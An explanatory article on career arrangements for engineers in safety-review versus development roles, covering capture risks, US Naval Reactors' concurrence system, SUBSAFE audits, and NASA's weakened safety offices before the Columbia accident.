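# Rotation, status and career paths of engineers in safety and development roles

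## What are safety and development roles, and how do people move between them?

Organisations that develop hazardous or complicated technology, such as nuclear reactors, spacecraft and AI systems, usually employ some engineers to build it and others to judge whether it is safe. They also have to decide whether engineers should move between the two roles during their careers. For example, an engineer might spend five years designing a relief valve for a reactor's cooling system. The safety group must review the valve before the programme commits to it, and because nobody else understands the valve as well, the group borrows her for a year to lead the review. She will need another job when the year ends, and the programme manager who is waiting for the valve to pass controls the jobs in her speciality.

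She is in some ways the best person for the task because she remembers which test the team rushed and which seal material it changed late, details an outsider might need months to find in the files. But she chose that seal material, her friends ran the test, and a harsh report will go to the manager she is about to ask for work. Even if she is honest, these ties could lead her to stop looking a little sooner than an outsider would.

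### Builders and reviewers

Builders are engineers or researchers whose job is to design, develop or deliver the system, and reviewers are those whose job is to assess whether it is safe or works as claimed. The terms describe jobs, so the valve engineer could be a builder in March and a reviewer in April.

Many engineers who work on safety are builders. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, uses the example of a washing machine whose door opens while the drum is turning. The engineer who designs a lock to keep that door shut is trying to prevent injuries, but is still a builder, because the lock is part of the product and someone else has to check whether it works. IEC 61508, the international standard for protective systems that rely on electronics and software, has four "safety integrity levels" for such functions. At the second level, a plant shutdown function that is expected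 to be needed less than once a year must fail fewer than one in a hundred times when it is needed. Engineers at the manufacturer design to that figure, and an outside firm such as TÜV or Exida usually certifies the result. AI companies have the same division, though they often call both kinds of work "safety" and may use the word in both job titles. For example, one researcher builds a safety feature by training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a colleague reviews it by trying to break the refusals.

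The two roles are even harder to separate when reviewers join a project early. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, advise makers of computer-controlled mining machinery to design safety in from the start, because hazards are easier and cheaper to deal with then. This is sensible, but a reviewer who gives good advice early has helped shape the design by the time of the final assessment. They define an "independent person" as someone separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of the phase of work under assessment, and an "independent department" as one separate from the departments responsible for that phase. The degree of independence they recommend depends on the integrity level. The valve engineer fails the test because she designed the valve. An engineer from the pump team next door would pass as an independent person, even if both engineers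 report to the same manager and hope for the same promotions, because the test considers who did the work but not whether one of them will later ask the other for a job.

Many reviewers can only advise, but some also hold technical authority, which is the power to set, interpret and waive technical requirements. This authority is kept separate from responsibility for cost and schedule. If a valve leaks slightly more than the specification allows, a reviewer without technical authority can report the leak, while someone with it can refuse to waive the limit, even if that delays the programme.

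### Five career arrangements

Some engineers spend their whole careers as reviewers. An engineer might join a certification firm after university, learn to assess shutdown systems, and review hundreds of them over forty years without ever designing one.

Under role rotation, an organisation plans for the same people to move between building and reviewing jobs. For example, a turbine designer might spend three years in the safety group and then return to design, perhaps a grade higher. Each fixed period in one job is called a tour. Engineers can also serve tours without role rotation, by moving from one building job to another and never reviewing anything.

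Secondment is a temporary loan of a person to another organisation, with a right to return. The US Office of Government Ethics (2017) gives a closely related example in its rules for federal employees. An accountant at a large corporation takes a two-year post at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. Her company thinks the post will improve her skills and grants her unpaid leave, and she agrees to return afterwards. Meanwhile, she must stay out of any particular matter that she knows would directly and predictably affect the company's finances.

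A person can also hold both jobs at once. In a ten-person firm, the engineer who writes the braking software may also check the steering software, because nobody else can. Laws sometimes put government auditors in a similar position. GAO's *Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for government auditors, covers the case where a statute gives an auditor a voting seat on the management committee of the body under audit. If no safeguard reduces the threat to the auditor's independence to an acceptable level, the auditor has to modify the usual statement of compliance with the standards.

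Under embedded safety, the engineers responsible for a system are also responsible for its safety, with no separate safety department or reviewing job. Elon Musk has defended this arrangement at the AI company xAI, saying that safety is everyone's job and that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that there was no safety at xAI whatsoever. An organisation chart looks the same whether every engineer is responsible for safety or none is, so an outsider has to examine the engineers' work to tell the difference.

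Large programmes, such as the US Navy's reactor programme, NASA and the Pentagon's test organisations, mix these arrangements in different ways. People also move without any plan. The revolving door is the movement of staff between an overseeing body and the organisations it oversees, as when an inspector leaves to work for a refinery she used to inspect, or a refinery engineer joins the inspectorate. Unlike staff on secondment, neither has been promised a way back.

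### Role rotation and posting limits

Managers use the word "rotation" for two largely unrelated measures, posting limits and role rotation. A posting limit caps how long a reviewer may oversee the same team, site or client, but the reviewer remains a reviewer. For example, an inspector who has overseen one refinery for five years hands it to a colleague and takes on another. Under role rotation, she would instead move to a different role, such as one in a design office.

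A posting limit is meant to stop an inspector from growing too comfortable with the people at one site. It doesn't help if her knowledge of design is twenty years out of date, and her successor must learn the refinery from the beginning. Role rotation is meant to keep inspectors' knowledge current, and it may also raise the low standing of reviewing work if able people pass through it on their way up. But it may well make independence harder to keep, because an inspector works among builders and later has to judge them.

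The international ethics code for accountants treats the underlying problems separately. *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025), by the staff of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), lists one section on employment with a client and another on long association with a client. An organisation can adopt a posting limit and role rotation together, or it can adopt only a posting limit, so that lifelong reviewers change sites every few years but never move into development.

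### Status, expertise and independence

Any of these arrangements has to answer for what it does to the status of reviewing, to the reviewers' expertise and to their independence.

Status is the standing of a job inside an organisation, seen in pay, rank, promotion and who applies for it. If good designers treat a transfer to the safety group as a demotion, the group has low status, even if senior managers say otherwise. Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, describes how a safety group can lose status because of its position. It pours "cold water" on production plans by raising doubts. When line managers then ask for help, it has an "empty gun", meaning it has nothing practical to offer within their budget and deadlines. Over time, the managers sideline it.

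Expertise here means knowing how the system works, how it is likely to fail, and how people build and run it in practice, which may differ from the written procedure. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) restrict internal auditors to jobs for which they have the skills or can acquire them. The standards list rotational programmes among the ways to learn.

The GAO rulebook divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think it is compromised. The valve engineer might be fully independent in mind, but she plainly lacks independence in appearance. That counts against her review even if it is entirely correct, because people who cannot check the valve themselves have to decide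 whether to trust her.

Expertise and independence are hard to combine in a reviewer. Recent building experience helps a reviewer understand the work, but it also creates ties to builders, and past and future ties can bias the reviewer's judgement. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, congressional staff asked Woods how to design a safety organisation. He recommended a group independent enough to question the organisation's decisions and involved enough to know what is going on, though he admitted that these requirements conflict. A group that managers keep at a distance ends up "tabulating irrelevant counts", and senior managers will sooner or later try to dominate a group without protection. He therefore wanted the group to have its own funding, leaders chosen outside the normal chain of command, and a daily part in matters such as technical standards and waivers.

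His remedies apply to organisations and leave the question of careers open. A safety group with its own budget still has to hire people, who come from other jobs and will mostly move on to others.

### Four routes to capture

Capture is a shift, intentional or not, in a reviewer's judgement towards the interests or outlook of those under review. It can result from hope of a future job, loyalty to former colleagues, reviewing one's own work, or familiarity from long contact. People confuse these causes, but they have different remedies.

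A reviewer may stand to gain or lose a future job. The Office of Government Ethics counts even early conversations about a job as "seeking employment". In one of its examples, a federal auditor is examining an Army contractor's accounts when the contractor's head of accounting asks whether he might be interested in leaving government. The auditor begins seeking employment when he asks what kind of work it would be. An official who puts the conversation off by saying she would like to talk once her current project is finished has also begun seeking the job. A drug reviewer who gives a company any answer short of a refusal about a job must hand the company's application to someone else. This duty to step aside, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recusal while seeking employment*, was still in force in July 2026.

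The rule is strict, but it applies only once some contact has taken place. An official who has spoken to nobody and only knows who hires in the field is not seeking employment under the rule. The valve engineer is in much the same position, and rules about outside offers would not cover her next job anyway, because it is inside her own organisation. Current pay can influence an engineer in the same way as the prospect of a future job. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against basing an auditor's appraisal and pay mainly on the opinions of the managers under review.

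Loyalty to colleagues from an earlier job can make a reviewer less strict. For example, a reviewer who once shared an office with the head of testing might accept that a missing test record "must be in the old system", though she would have made a stranger produce it and expects nothing in return for the leniency. Under US federal ethics rules, the relationships that can put an official's impartiality in doubt include one with any employer the official served within the last year (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

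Self-review is judging work that one did or approved in an earlier job. It can make mistakes easier to miss, as when people proofread their own letters. The valve engineer would face this problem even if all her old colleagues had retired, because she chose the seal. The Institute of Internal Auditors bars internal auditors from assessing specific activities they used to be responsible for, and presumes their objectivity is impaired if they held that responsibility within the previous 12 months. A year is a natural interval for accounts, which close annually, but a seal may stay in a valve for decades, so an engineer may have to review her own decision long after any such period has ended.

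Familiarity develops through the reviewing job itself and requires no earlier or later tie. An inspector who has visited one refinery every month for eight years may come to like the manager and to assume that the pressure gauge by the north tank "always reads high". GAO emphasizes the relationship, such as a senior auditor's long association with the audited body. The Institute of Internal Auditors emphasizes the assumptions a reviewer carries over from past experience. Auditors' categories do not match these four routes exactly, since GAO counts loyalty to a group as a form of bias and puts several kinds of close personal ties under familiarity.

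The definitions are enough to work out where each career arrangement could sway reviewers' judgements, but finding out how much this happens in practice requires evidence.

| Arrangement | Hope of a future job | Loyalty to former colleagues | Self-review | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong reviewing career | Low, unless reviewers leave through the revolving door | Low | None, apart from earlier reviews | High without a posting limit |
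| Role rotation | High: the next tour is among builders | High | High if people review their old projects | Limited by the length of the tour |
| Secondment | High if reviewing the home organisation, which has a job waiting | High if reviewing the home organisation | Avoidable by choice of assignment | Limited by the length of the loan |
| Both jobs at once | High: builders' managers may also control pay and promotion | The colleagues are current ones | Avoidable only by checking other people's work | High |
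| Embedded safety | High, for the same reason | The colleagues are current ones | Built in | High |

GAO tells auditors to weigh such threats both individually and together, because they can add up. The valve engineer faces several. When an impairment looks unavoidable, the Institute of Internal Auditors suggests giving the work to someone else, postponing it until the right staff are free, changing its scope, or hiring an outside firm. Each would make the review more independent. But a replacement would learn about the hurried test and the late change of seal only if someone had recorded them in the files.

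## How does the US naval nuclear propulsion programme staff its safety judgements?

Naval Reactors is the US government organisation responsible for the nuclear power plants in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, founded it in the late 1940s and ran it for 34 years. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it oversees each reactor from the first design requirements to disposal decades later. It is a long-running example of embedded safety.

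NASA (2003) studied Naval Reactors for lessons it could apply to human spaceflight, and described its staffing in detail. The head of Naval Reactors' safety section checked and signed the factual parts, so the description is partly the programme's account of itself. At the time, headquarters in Washington had about 380 staff, including 300 engineers, and another 240 people worked in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. Together they were responsible for 103 reactors and oversaw two laboratories with about 5,500 employees, roughly nine for each government employee. The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest of any US military post.

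The arrangement is still in place, and Admiral W. J. Houston was director in May 2026. That month, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) put the combined staff of the programme's laboratory sites at over 8,000. The headquarters figures are more than twenty years old and may be out of date.

### A career at Naval Reactors

Most of the technical staff at headquarters begin as naval officers. Three senior members of staff interview applicants, such as students near the top of their engineering class, and then the director interviews every candidate. Krahn (1996) describes the questions in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, drawing on his years at headquarters from 1979 to 1983. An interviewer might set a calculus problem or ask for a principle of thermodynamics, then turn to world affairs or hobbies, because the programme did not want bookworms.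 Interviewers cared most about intelligence, forcefulness and common sense.

An engineer who gets in commits to five years. She takes an introductory reactor course and then spends six months at a reactor engineering school at the Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh. In Krahn's time, the students finished by designing a naval reactor and had to show that it would shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out of the core. They then worked shifts at a prototype plant for three weeks and spent two weeks at a shipyard.

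Back at headquarters, the engineer becomes a "cognizant engineer", responsible for a particular component or system. Her seniors gradually give her the authority to sign decisions on the programme's behalf. After five years, managers assess her intake and offer the best engineers a choice between staying as naval officers and becoming civil servants. Krahn called the first tour a trial period and said that engineers who struggled through it despite help were not asked to stay.

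Engineers who succeed in this career are given review work. Krahn listed audits of contractors and shipyards, and safety examinations of ships, among the assignments that showed that an engineer had "made it". Engineers also competed to run a field office. A candidate first learned the work of every important division at headquarters, then spent one or two years as an assistant in the field, passing written and oral exams specific to that site. If the head of the office endorsed her, she could then lead an office of her own. The posting was temporary, and if it went well she could expect a senior management job at headquarters. Most top managers had taken this route.

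These offices do the daily checking. In 2003 each laboratory had about 70 field staff and each shipyard had between 6 and 20. Inspectors at a shipyard usually arrive unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts, and can stop an unsafe operation immediately. For lesser problems they write a deficiency report, and the manager responsible has a week to reply with a remedy. The head of the office talks privately with the director at least every two weeks.

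Woods described safety groups that managers sideline, and the field offices seem to have avoided this. Ambitious engineers want a field office posting because the programme's leaders have held one. The field offices also have some protection against capture by the contractor. A field head's next job is at headquarters, so she has little to gain from pleasing the contractor, and she leaves before spending a whole career among the same people.

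### Does the programme rotate builders and reviewers?

Naval Reactors mostly does not rotate people between building and reviewing. Many people believe it does, probably partly because staff move between headquarters and the field. Laboratories and contractors do the detailed design, and contractors and shipyards build the equipment. Headquarters sets the requirements and approves or rejects what the laboratories propose, while the field offices inspect the work. An engineer who goes from headquarters to a field office and back has therefore overseen other people's work throughout, rather than joining a design group at a laboratory such as Bettis and then returning to judge its designs.

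In the early years, Rickover hired some specialists from contractors, in fields such as reactor physics. But by the 1960s, headquarters was training its own staff from graduation and avoided recruiting experienced outsiders.

Rickover also fought the Navy's practice of rotating its engineering officers every three or four years between designing, maintaining and buying ships. He thought nobody could master a nuclear job in that time, and he repeatedly won extensions for his officers. The Navy's promotion system penalised them for staying put, and as Krahn tells it, they either resigned their commissions and stayed as civilians or left the programme. Resisting rotation gave Naval Reactors its deep expertise but damaged its early officers' naval careers. The programme could offer them civilian careers instead, which a smaller organisation might not have been able to do.

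Most of the people who move in and out of reviewing are operators. One headquarters section, which must agree to any substantial change in how crews use the equipment, includes sailors on a shore tour from the fleet. They know what it is like to run a reactor at sea and will probably go back to doing so.

### Concurrence in place of a safety department

Naval Reactors relies on concurrence, which means that engineers from the other technical sections with a stake in a decision agree to it before headquarters acts. A question about a fluid component such as a relief valve, for example, involves the section for that component, the section for fluid systems, the project officer for the ship, and perhaps the materials and reactor safety groups. Elsewhere, a safety department might instead review a design after the engineers have finished it.

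If a laboratory wants to change the seal in the valve, its engineers write a recommendation without first asking what headquarters would accept, so that the advice is their own. They must include any dissenting opinion and explain why they did not follow it. At headquarters, the cognizant engineer asks colleagues for comments, decides on an answer and writes the reply.

The engineer then circulates this reply inside headquarters as a "tissue", which is supposed to be her best effort, not a rough draft. Some recipients have to concur and others only receive copies. Anyone who gets a copy can ask to join the concurrence list or propose somebody else for it, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward colleague. The director gets a pink copy and can put the reply on hold.

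Each reviewing engineer must find the change acceptable in her own speciality and suitable overall. A materials specialist could therefore object to a seal that is made of a sound material but is too hard for a crew to replace at sea. If the engineers cannot agree, their section heads try to settle the matter. Anyone who still objects writes a dissent, and the director hears the case, then decides it or orders more analysis. If the letter changes substantially, the author must go back to everyone who has already agreed.

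Naval Reactors employs safety specialists. In 2003, the head of its reactor safety and analysis section was one of 25 section heads. He had no reactor system of his own to deliver, so he was under less pressure to trade safety against cost. The section carries out formal safety analyses and keeps up with the rules for civilian reactors. It has an equal voice in decisions but no veto, and disputes about safety go up to the director like any others. The engineer in charge of a component, such as a valve, is still responsible for its safety.

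NASA compared this with its own space shuttle programme, where the programme manager settled technical disputes. The independent directors of engineering and safety could make recommendations and, if the manager rejected them, appeal to the head of their space centre. At Naval Reactors, the decision begins with the lead technical section, and the project officer cannot simply overrule that section to protect the schedule.

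When one laboratory leads the design of a new reactor, the other reviews the design and also takes the lead on some of the components. Each laboratory has a safety committee that reports to its general manager but can only comment. When a shipyard tests a new reactor, representatives of the yard, the field office, the crew and the design laboratory must all agree on the test documents, and any of them can stop an unsafe operation.

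For an individual engineer, concurrence is most like holding a development job and a safety job at once. She might write a letter about a valve one day and review a colleague's letter about a pump the next. Her knowledge stays current without a tour in a safety group, and nobody has to persuade good designers to join one. The engineers also record the reasons for technical decisions in "Why?" documents, from which a later reviewer could learn about a late change of seal even after the designer had left.

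The drawback is that she will need the pump engineer's agreement next month, so both have a reason to be accommodating. It is hard to know from outside how often this softens a review. The programme tries to counter it by making engineers responsible for their decisions throughout their careers, so a lenient reviewer may later have to answer for the result. Its leaders also ask for disagreement. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions before an important decision. Staff attend a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the seminar stresses that managers must seek out minority views. Instructors had given it 143 times by May 2003.

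A more serious weakness is that one person, the director, settles every unresolved dispute and is also responsible for delivering the reactors. An eight-year term probably helps a director to resist short-term pressure, but it could also leave the programme with a poor director for a long time. In 2003 the only regular outside reviewers of the plants' safety were the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, and its advisory committee, both of which examined new designs.

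### SUBSAFE's separate compliance office

The Navy handles flooding differently. The submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963, and two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme meant to keep seawater out of submarines and ensure they can recover if it gets in. NASA (2002) described how SUBSAFE divides authority. Programme managers are responsible for delivering submarines. The Navy's ship design and engineering directorate holds technical authority over the SUBSAFE requirements, so a manager who wants to depart from one must ask the directorate for permission. A separate office, then called 92Q and now 07Q, checks that shipyards and designers have complied.

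In 1985, 22 years after the loss of Thresher and long after the requirements were written, the Navy created this compliance office to audit submarines before their sea trials. A senior review group began work the next year because incidents at shipyards suggested that people were losing their focus on safety. Requirements and a shared memory of the accident had apparently not been enough to keep standards up for two decades.

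The office carries out two kinds of audit. A functional audit examines whether an organisation, such as a shipyard, has sound procedures and follows them. A certification audit examines a particular submarine. After major maintenance, auditors choose at least three critical components and trace each one's history. For a valve, they would ask who installed it, who inspected the work, whether those people had the right training, where the test results are and where the metal came from. The shipyard must resolve certain findings before the crew can rehearse operations at the pier. NASA concluded that budget pressure had relatively little effect on the office, because a submarine without certification cannot go to sea for normal service.

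The office is permanent but borrows most of its auditors. According to Norfolk Naval Shipyard's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs* (2022), the teams consist of people who do this kind of work every day at headquarters, shipyards and other Navy sites. Functional auditors need at least two years of relevant experience and must have taken part in two audits. Certification auditors need three years in the SUBSAFE programme, a training course and at least two audits inside their own organisation. They then serve as trainees on at least two of the Navy's central audits and need a good report from the team leader.

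In early 2022 Norfolk had 32 active auditors, who had spent a total of 630 weeks on audits over their careers, or about 20 weeks each. Fifteen of them had recently spent a total of 28 weeks checking the work of Huntington Ingalls Industries, a private shipbuilder, on the submarine USS Helena. Auditing is much closer to role rotation than anything in an ordinary Naval Reactors career, but each audit lasts days or weeks instead of years. Auditors keep their regular jobs, so they don't have to find new ones when an audit ends.

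The short spells also let auditors take good ideas home, since they usually see a shipyard that does similar work in a different way. Commander Jesse Nice, then director of submarine safety and quality assurance, called auditing one of the best ways he had seen for experts to share knowledge. Norfolk Naval Shipyard presents it as an excellent way to develop a career. That article was meant to recruit auditors, though, so it is better evidence of how the Navy wants its engineers to see the work than of how promotion boards treat it.

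Borrowed auditors have some of the ties to the people they audit that worry designers of review systems. If Norfolk's engineers audit another yard this year, that yard's engineers may later be on the team that audits Norfolk. A permanent office that chooses the teams can avoid the worst pairings and notice if one yard's auditors never find anything. The risk is greater in a shipyard's internal audits, where auditors judge their own colleagues. After maintenance lasting less than six months, the Navy does not require a central certification audit and relies on the yard's audit and a check by the fleet command that operates the submarine. The central office checks how well this process works when it next audits the yard.

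### The fleet's examining boards

A Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board visits each nuclear-powered ship once a year, usually for two or three days, to examine the crew. In 2002 the Atlantic and Pacific fleets had one board each. The examiners set written exams for the whole engineering department, interview selected sailors, read the records and watch the crew respond to simulated emergencies. They report to the ship's superior command and, separately, to Naval Reactors, whose director sets the standards.

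A board has four to seven members, including one or two senior officers who have commanded a ship. A former captain knows how a crew prepares for an inspection and where it might hide a weakness, and has enough rank to tell another captain that the ship did badly. The Navy gets this experience by assigning officers to the boards after a command at sea, so it does not need a separate profession of examiners.

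These officers remain part of the fleet whose ships they examine. One who hopes for a larger command may be wary of embarrassing an admiral who will have a say in the appointment. But the admiral may want to hear about a weak crew before it has an accident, and Naval Reactors receives the results through its own channel. The examiner's incentives therefore depend a good deal on whether senior officers reward candour.

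### What the safety record can prove

By 2003, Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) This impressive record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it looks. If accidents happened at random and at a constant rate, the record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, or about one every 17 years for a fleet of 103 reactors.

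The programme's safety record also has explanations that have little to do with careers. Naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly when something goes wrong, so operators have time to act. NASA noted that failures on the shuttle, or in other parts of a submarine, are more likely to turn into a catastrophe quickly. The programme had also built 27 plant designs and put them in 210 ships, with each design drawing on experience from earlier ones. Good engineers are part of the reason the designs are so forgiving, so the explanations based on design and staffing overlap. Nobody has run the same reactors with a conventional safety department, so any estimate of staffing's effect is a guess.

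Outside investigators have supported some of the programme's claims. In the early 1990s GAO spent 14 months examining its environmental, health and safety practices, with free access to people and records. GAO's team read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports from the programme's land-based reactors and found that most concerned small matters, such as blown fuses and loose wires. GAO told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies. More recently, Mueller and colleagues reported 0.73 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, against 2.6 across US industry in 2024. The programme compiled its own figures, which cover ordinary workplace injuries at laboratories and training sites, not reactor incidents.

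The programme's checks have also missed cheating. In August 2014 the Navy announced that it was expelling at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The cheating had gone undetected for at least seven years. It did not cause a reactor accident, but the programme relies heavily on exams to decide whom it can trust with a reactor. Careful selection and a strong sense of personal responsibility did not stop these sailors from helping one another cheat.

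### Could other organisations copy it?

Krahn thought the Department of Energy should learn from Naval Reactors. He was on the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that advises the department on its nuclear weapons sites, and his paper appeared as an appendix to one of the board's reports. The department and Naval Reactors both paid contractors to do most of the work, but in his view Naval Reactors gave its contractors "technical direction", while the department practised "management oversight".

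The difference is what the government's engineers know. If a laboratory says that a cracked pipe is safe, a manager without technical training can check that it followed the right procedure and filed the report on time, while an engineer who understands the metal can ask why the laboratory assumed the crack would grow so slowly. Krahn argued that government engineers had to be as good as the contractor's best people, or they would come to depend on the contractor's advice. He therefore wanted the department to select, train and test its staff more rigorously, and to make jobs at its headquarters attractive and prestigious enough to keep them.

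Krahn accepted that the two organisations did different work, but he pointed out that both had to make nuclear safety judgements and supervise contractors, and he proposed adapting the methods instead of copying them exactly. He also noted that Naval Reactors' early hiring had mixed results and that Rickover had to let some people go.

This is a reasonable argument for technical competence, but a weaker one for the whole personnel system. Krahn was a former insider describing an organisation he admired, and he had no example of another agency that had adopted its methods and become safer. Naval Reactors also has advantages that a personnel office cannot create. It has always had one mission. It recruits through the Navy's officer training programmes, and at one time it considered only the top tenth of a graduating class for headquarters, which not every public agency can do.

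The programme's relationship with its contractors is also unusual. In 2003 the laboratories' operators received a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonuses, so a manager could stop work to investigate a fault without losing a payment for finishing on time. Component makers typically had fixed-price contracts, which give a firm a reason to save money, but the programme had government inspectors watch the critical processes.

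NASA also credited long relationships with contractors, though the companies have changed. When Krahn wrote in 1996, Westinghouse had run the Bettis laboratory from the start. A Bechtel subsidiary was running it by 2003, and by 2026 Fluor Marine Propulsion operated both Bettis and the other laboratory, Knolls. The laboratories have remained devoted to naval reactors, and that continuity may matter more than which company manages them.

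The report that included Krahn's paper called for better hiring, but it also raised a problem that better engineers would not have solved. According to NR-HA, a historical association for the programme, it criticised the department for placing its internal nuclear safety oversight under an assistant secretary rather than having it report directly to the Secretary of Energy. Eight years later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* still discussed how the department could organise itself for safety.

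In 2003, after the loss of Columbia, a NASA team that had seen both Navy arrangements proposed stronger independent engineering and compliance organisations, and suggested SUBSAFE as a possible model for the compliance organisation. It did not recommend that NASA dissolve its safety offices and make everyone responsible for safety. The board investigating the accident was also looking to the Navy for a model. Embedded safety at Naval Reactors depends on decades of selection and training, and on engineers who expect to stay. An agency can set up an audit office much sooner than it can develop that workforce.

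## Why did safety careers lose prestige at NASA, and what changed after Columbia?

NASA has had separate safety offices since 1967, whereas at Naval Reactors the engineers in charge of a system are also responsible for its safety. By 2003 NASA's safety reviewers had little influence over the space shuttle, although they looked more independent on paper than their counterparts at Naval Reactors.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the front edge of a wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The board also remarked in passing that "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige", but it gave no figures for pay, promotion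 or job applications to support this judgement. It did trace how the safety offices had lost money, people and expertise, which would have given an ambitious engineer good reasons to work elsewhere.

### Safety offices that depended on the programmes

In the early 1960s NASA's human spaceflight programme paid for a reliability and quality office, but the office had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. After a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still advises NASA from outside. Congress also required NASA to set up separate safety offices at its headquarters and its human spaceflight centres.

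After the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, NASA hired Jerome Lederer, a pioneer of system safety, to build a programme in that field, which studies how a system can cause an accident even if each part works as intended. NASA's engineers may never have accepted the programme. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, note that many employees resented the outside oversight that followed the fire.

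The new offices still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. A manager who disliked a safety office's advice could buy less of it the following year instead of overruling it. Even a reviewer with no plans to change jobs therefore had a reason to keep the programme's managers happy.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of its boosters. The Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan to investigate, called NASA's safety system "silent". Safety staff had been missing from critical discussions, including a teleconference with the booster's manufacturer the night before launch.

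The commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA created the office that July but, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later pointed out, did not give it that authority. Headquarters could write safety policy, but the engineers who were supposed to carry it out worked for each spaceflight centre's own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and still relied on programmes for much of its funding.

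In 1990 the General Accounting Office concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. It reported that most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. NASA did not adopt central funding, and the Columbia board found the same problem 13 years later.

Meanwhile, the shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. A 1995 review led by Christopher Kraft, a former director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, described the shuttle as a mature system, about as safe as current technology allowed. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld recount that the review recommended cutting back safety, reliability and quality assurance, and dismissed people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". This probably made safety a much less attractive career.

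In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept "insight", following the work through reviews and statistics. The programme cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over the management jobs of monitoring the contractor. NASA's remaining reviewers therefore knew less about the shuttle and saw less of it.

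The harm took time to show. In November 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA commissioned another review, which found that the safety organisation was not independent enough and that cost-cutting was weakening risk management.

System safety also lost status because NASA had placed it in quality assurance, which Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe as often one of the less prestigious engineering groups. They say that colleagues often ignored or stigmatised system safety engineers and sometimes ostracised them. At times a single system safety engineer served an entire centre. Their account draws partly on their own experience and on conversations with current and former NASA safety engineers, so it mostly reflects the view from the safety side. They add that the better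 safety engineers are at preventing accidents, the easier it is for others to think nobody needed them.

### How the programme took over a review panel

In 1981 NASA set up a panel to examine new hazards on the shuttle and decide whether engineers had dealt with them properly. Its chair and members came from the safety organisations. The shuttle programme then asked to send advisers. A few years later these advisers had become members, and eventually they began to lead the panel.

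By 2000 the programme office was responsible for the panel, and programme staff outnumbered the safety engineers on it. One of the programme staff also chaired it, which broke a NASA-wide rule. After an uproar, NASA dropped a proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld conclude that the panel had become just another programme review.

The early steps are easy to defend, because builders know a great deal about hazards and a safety panel that refused to hear from them would make worse decisions. But nobody limited how many builders could join or what they could do there, so the programme's managers could take over the panel without persuading any of the safety engineers.

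The panel also lost the power to choose what it reviewed. It came to review only "out-of-family" problems, meaning those outside NASA's previous experience. Foam had been falling off the fuel tank for about 20 years, so NASA treated it as familiar and the panel did not review it.

### One official with four roles

The board's clearest example of a conflict of interest was the head of the shuttle division in the safety office at Johnson, who held four roles. He ran the division for the centre, served as the shuttle programme's manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance, advised the head of the programme on safety, and organised a safety review for NASA headquarters before each launch.

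Suppose the programme safety manager's own division accepted an engineering analysis of ice on the fuel tank. He would tell the head of the programme that the hazard was under control, then run the review from which headquarters was meant to learn whether the programme had dealt with its hazards. If the analysis was wrong, headquarters would probably find out only if he criticised his own division and his own advice.

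The division chief was judging work he was still doing himself. An organisation chart would have shown separate safety checks at the centre, in the programme and at headquarters, but all three depended on the same person. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the position a "single point of failure", the engineering term for a part that can bring down a whole system by itself.

The division chief openly acted for both the centre and the programme. In March 2001 NASA's inspector general criticised overlapping responsibilities in the same part of the organisation. But people had grown used to the arrangement, and it must have been convenient to deal with one person who already knew the hazards.

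The Kennedy Space Center in Florida had assigned its safety staff to the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch, and the board worried that quality inspectors there would become too "familiar" with the work they were supposed to check.

### Why reviewers usually agreed with the programme

According to the board, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or try to win a committee argument against people who almost always had more information and more analytic capacity.

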